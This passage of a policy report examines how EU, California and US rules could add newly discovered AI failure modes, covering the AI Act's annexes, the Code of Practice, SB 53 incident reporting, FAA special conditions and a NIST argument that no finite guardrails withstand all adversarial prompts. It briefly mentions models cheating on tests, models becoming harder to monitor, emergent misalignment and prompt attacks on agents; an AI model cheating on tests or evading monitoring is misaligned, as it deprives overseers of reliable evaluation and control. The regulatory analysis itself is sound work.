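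The Commission appears not to have added a use this way yet. It has had little reason to hurry, since the rules for Annex III don't apply until December 2027. The power is also narrow, because a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission could probably add another kind of hiring software, but it would have much more trouble adding companion chatbots, since no area covers friendship. According to Uuk, members of the Act's advisory forum discussed AI companions and agents in November 2026 as possible topics for advice. If they recommend new rules for companions, legislators will probably have to write them.

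Annex III also lists uses, so it has no category for a failure such as a model cheating on tests, which can happen in any of those uses.

The list of banned practices has changed, but only through full legislation. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, before the Grok images appeared. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X and Grok, and in March the Council and Parliament each added a ban to their version of the Omnibus. Euronews dates their agreement to 7 May. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July and expanded the list from eight practices to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. The two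 new bans, on generating child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people without their consent, have applied since 2 December.

The ban came eleven months after the scandal, whereas EPA took more than eleven years to add one solvent to its list of air pollutants. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. A suitable bill was already moving, there was a public outcry in many countries, and the harm was easy to understand. Researchers who find a failure in a laboratory, before it has hurt anyone, will rarely have any of these advantages.

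### Revising the Code of Practice

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, so the first review is due by mid-2027. The AI Office can propose an update earlier if the technology or the risks change, and can issue guidance in the meantime.

In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who chaired the drafting went further, calling for regular updates, such as every two years, and for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. But the Code is voluntary. The Commission will invite signatories to sign any updated text, and they may withdraw at any time. If the AI Office added cheating on tests to the mandatory risks, a developer that disliked the change could decline it. A company outside the Code has to show by other means how it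 complies and can expect more requests for information, but the companies with the worst results on a new risk would still have the most to gain by refusing.

Signatories also meet the AI Office in a taskforce. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed how to apply existing measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Subjects included how data on the use of released models can help to assess risk, and clauses that let a developer proceed because a competitor has deployed something unsafe. The attack on Hugging Face had become public only the day before. The taskforce could be a good place to hear about new failures early, but CADE's account of the meeting mentions no proposals to change the list of risks.

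### Duties to look beyond the list

The Code can cover new risks much faster through its duty to identify unlisted risks than through its revision procedure. When signatories compile their own list of risks, they must take account of relevant information from the AI Office, including anything it publishes, and from the Act's scientific panel and other bodies the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The AI Office could therefore publish a short notice about a new failure, without any amendment to the Code, and every signatory would have to consider it in its next full risk assessment, which it must carry out before releasing a model.

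Signatories must also reassess their own safety frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The Code's examples of such reasons include serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models from other companies. On that wording, the attack on Hugging Face should have prompted reviews at several developers, not only at OpenAI. Each update needs a version number and a log of what changed and why, a fuller record than Jigsaw provided for its toxicity classifier.

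The Code's use of "state of the art" also helps. The European Commission's text defines the term as the forefront of research, going beyond best practice. The draft European standard prEN 18228 has a less strict definition, which would let a provider leave out a test published last month, while a signatory of the Code would have trouble justifying that omission.

Regulators have already used broad duties to ask about problems that are not on the mandatory list. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 for more details about their recent incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It could ask about monitoring even though the Code has no mandatory entry called "hard to monitor".

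As with discrimination, the company itself decides whether a risk is systemic, which weakens the open-ended duty. In an open letter to EU leaders, groups including The Future Society complained that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. Without that capacity, the duty can produce little more than a paragraph in a confidential report.

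### California's yearly review

California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, includes an annual review, but only of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). These definitions concern which companies the law applies to, so reviewing them does not solve the problem of ageing lists. At present, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of its affiliates.

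The list for review includes neither the definition of a "critical safety incident" nor that of "catastrophic risk", which requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The state could therefore correctly update which companies the law covers every year and still ask them about the wrong failures.

The Department of Technology carries out the review and can only make recommendations, so any change needs a new statute. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a due date for every year to 2039.

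SB 53's incident-reporting rules are more promising. Developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which legislators could use to find missing categories.

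The process would be slow, though. Suppose a developer discovers a new kind of incident on 2 January 2027 and reports it two weeks later. The yearly summary might not mention it until January 2028. If a legislator then introduces a bill and it passes that autumn, it would normally take effect on 1 January 2029, two years after the incident. The summary can also include only incidents that met the old definition, and because it must be anonymised and aggregated, it may give the number of incidents without the technical detail needed to define a new failure.

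### Living documents and expiry dates

NIST can revise its framework at any time, but its promise of a "living document" has so far led to the political revision, which was still unfinished after more than a year. The framework is voluntary, so neither it nor its revisions create any duty.

Ojanen mentions sunset clauses, which make a rule expire on a fixed date, among the tools for keeping law current. Anyone who wants to keep the old text must then get it renewed. A June 2026 draft bill in the US House of Representatives contained a sunset clause, though it applied to an override of state laws on AI development rather than to a list of failures. The override would have lasted three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

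The same draft also shows how legislators tend to treat expiry dates. It would have extended a 2015 cyberattack information-sharing law until 2035. Congress had let that law lapse for about six weeks during a government shutdown in autumn 2025, though nobody had decided that companies should stop sharing the information. A sunset clause pushes legislators to act but can't make them think carefully. If they do nothing, the law's protection expires along with its outdated detail.

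Letting only the details expire would be safer. A law could keep a permanent duty to control hateful output but make any named classifier or threshold lapse after two years. If officials were late to replace them, companies would still have the duty and would have to justify their own choice of test. For a rule based on Perspective API, this would have worked much better than a permanent reference to the tool.

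### Special conditions for new aircraft designs

US aviation law has a procedure for designs that its existing rules don't cover, which AI law mostly lacks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an aircraft type's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. If existing standards don't adequately cover a "novel or unusual design feature", the FAA writes special conditions for that design alone. These must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. The FAA has issued hundreds of them, and normally publishes them for comment, which takes months.

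One set concerned the Boeing 787, which used large lithium-ion batteries. The standards for aircraft batteries were written when aircraft used older types, which are less likely to catch fire. In October 2007, four years before the first passenger flight, the FAA issued special conditions that, among other things, required the design to prevent battery temperature or pressure from rising uncontrollably. The FAA could do this without first rewriting the rules for every aircraft or waiting for an accident.

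Then in January 2013, batteries on two 787s failed within ten days, one of them in a parked aircraft in Boston, and the FAA grounded the US fleet until Boeing had redesigned the installation. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours by then. The FAA had named the right failure years in advance, but it had accepted evidence from Boeing that turned out to be badly wrong. Boeing's tests had not shown that a short circuit in one cell could spread to the others.

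An AI regulator could use special conditions in much the same way. If a new model could change its own memory between tasks, for example, the regulator could require a test for failures this might cause without first amending a general list. But the FAA can impose conditions because nobody may sell an aircraft without its approval. Neither the EU's AI Office nor any US agency approves general-purpose models before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the nearest proposal, a Senate draft that would let the US government block unsafe models. An agency with that power could allow a release only if the developer ran an extra test.

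It would also have to attach the condition to a developer's later models, because a condition written for a single AI model could be obsolete within months. An airliner keeps the same basic design for decades, so a condition written in 2007 still matters today.

### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST publicised what looks like a mathematical argument against fixed lists. Its author, NIST scientist Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, meaning an input designed to make a model break its rules. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in a version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It runs roughly like this:

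1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because an attacker can always make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
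3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of that statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all prompts and proofs and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. That program consists of a fixed part plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
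5. A program of 10,020 bits has then output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify any such statement, although infinitely many are true.

A second theorem extends the result to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt.

The argument proves less than NIST says it does. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that could produce the prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. A filter that rejected everything would stop every attack, though it would be useless. The conclusion that some harmful prompt always gets through requires further assumptions about how many harmless prompts the filter must accept and how well it can tell them from harmful ones. Experience supports the conclusion better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites tests in which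 prompt attacks on agents succeeded almost every time, and points out that nobody could try every prompt that fits into a modern model.

In any case, NIST gives sound practical advice. It recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails, and that they plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks too expensive for most attackers, since nobody can make them impossible.

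Even so, a list of failure modes could still be complete. There may be infinitely many ways to trick a model into explaining how to build a bomb, but they all fit under one category. The advice affects how developers are tested on that category. If a standard named 500 adversarial prompts and let a developer pass by blocking them, attackers would use a different prompt. A standard that required developers to add newly discovered attacks every month would hold up better, and it could keep the same category for years. Vassilev suggests that the method may apply to other policies that organisations enforce through technical rules, such as those for self-managing computer networks. Such rules are more like fixed tests than names of harms.

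### How fast a new failure could become a duty

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to bad behaviour more broadly, is a good test case because researchers first described it in February 2025 and neither NIST's profile nor the Code has an entry for it. The table assumes researchers discover a similar failure today. The times are rough estimates based on the cases above.

| Route | Who has to act | Likely time | Result |
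|---|---|---|---|
| EU: notice to signatories of the Code | AI Office | Weeks, then the developer's next release | Signatories must consider the failure but may decide it isn't a systemic risk |
| EU: new entry in the Code | AI Office and signatories | Probably mid-2027 | Covers only companies that sign the update |
| EU: new entry in Annex III | Nobody can | – | Annex III lists uses, not failures |
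| EU: amendment of the AI Act | Commission, Parliament and Council | About 11 months if a suitable bill is already moving, otherwise years | Binds everyone it names |
| US: NIST guidance | NIST | About three months after a serious incident | Voluntary |
| US: change to a developer's own framework under SB 53 | The developer | Days or weeks | California can fine the developer for not following it |
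| US: new California law | State legislature and governor | About a year | Binds the developers it covers |
| US: federal law | Congress and the president | Unknown | Depends on the bill |

The fastest EU route relies on an existing duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks whether or not anyone has named them, and the AI Office's notice would make it hard for a signatory to claim it didn't know about the risk. In the actual case, the duty began to apply in August 2025, six months after the discovery, and the Commission could enforce it a year after that. A failure discovered now wouldn't face the same delay. But the duty falls on the original developer, and a small company that trains the model further for one narrow job would usually be exempt, even though its training causes the failure.

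In the United States, the quickest way to make a new test binding is for a developer to adopt it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't prescribe standards, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. If a developer added a test for emergent misalignment to its framework and then failed to run it, the state could seek up to $1 million for each violation. But nobody can make the developer add the test, and the developer could later remove it if it proved inconvenient, as long as it published its reasons within 30 days.

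Congress might close that route. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and the House and Senate drafts would both override state laws to some extent. The Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, as Stan reports. Depending on its wording, the duty could cover an unnamed failure as soon as someone discovered it. But unless an agency issued more specific rules, a developer might not learn whether "care" included testing for emergent misalignment until a court decided, possibly years after the model was retired.
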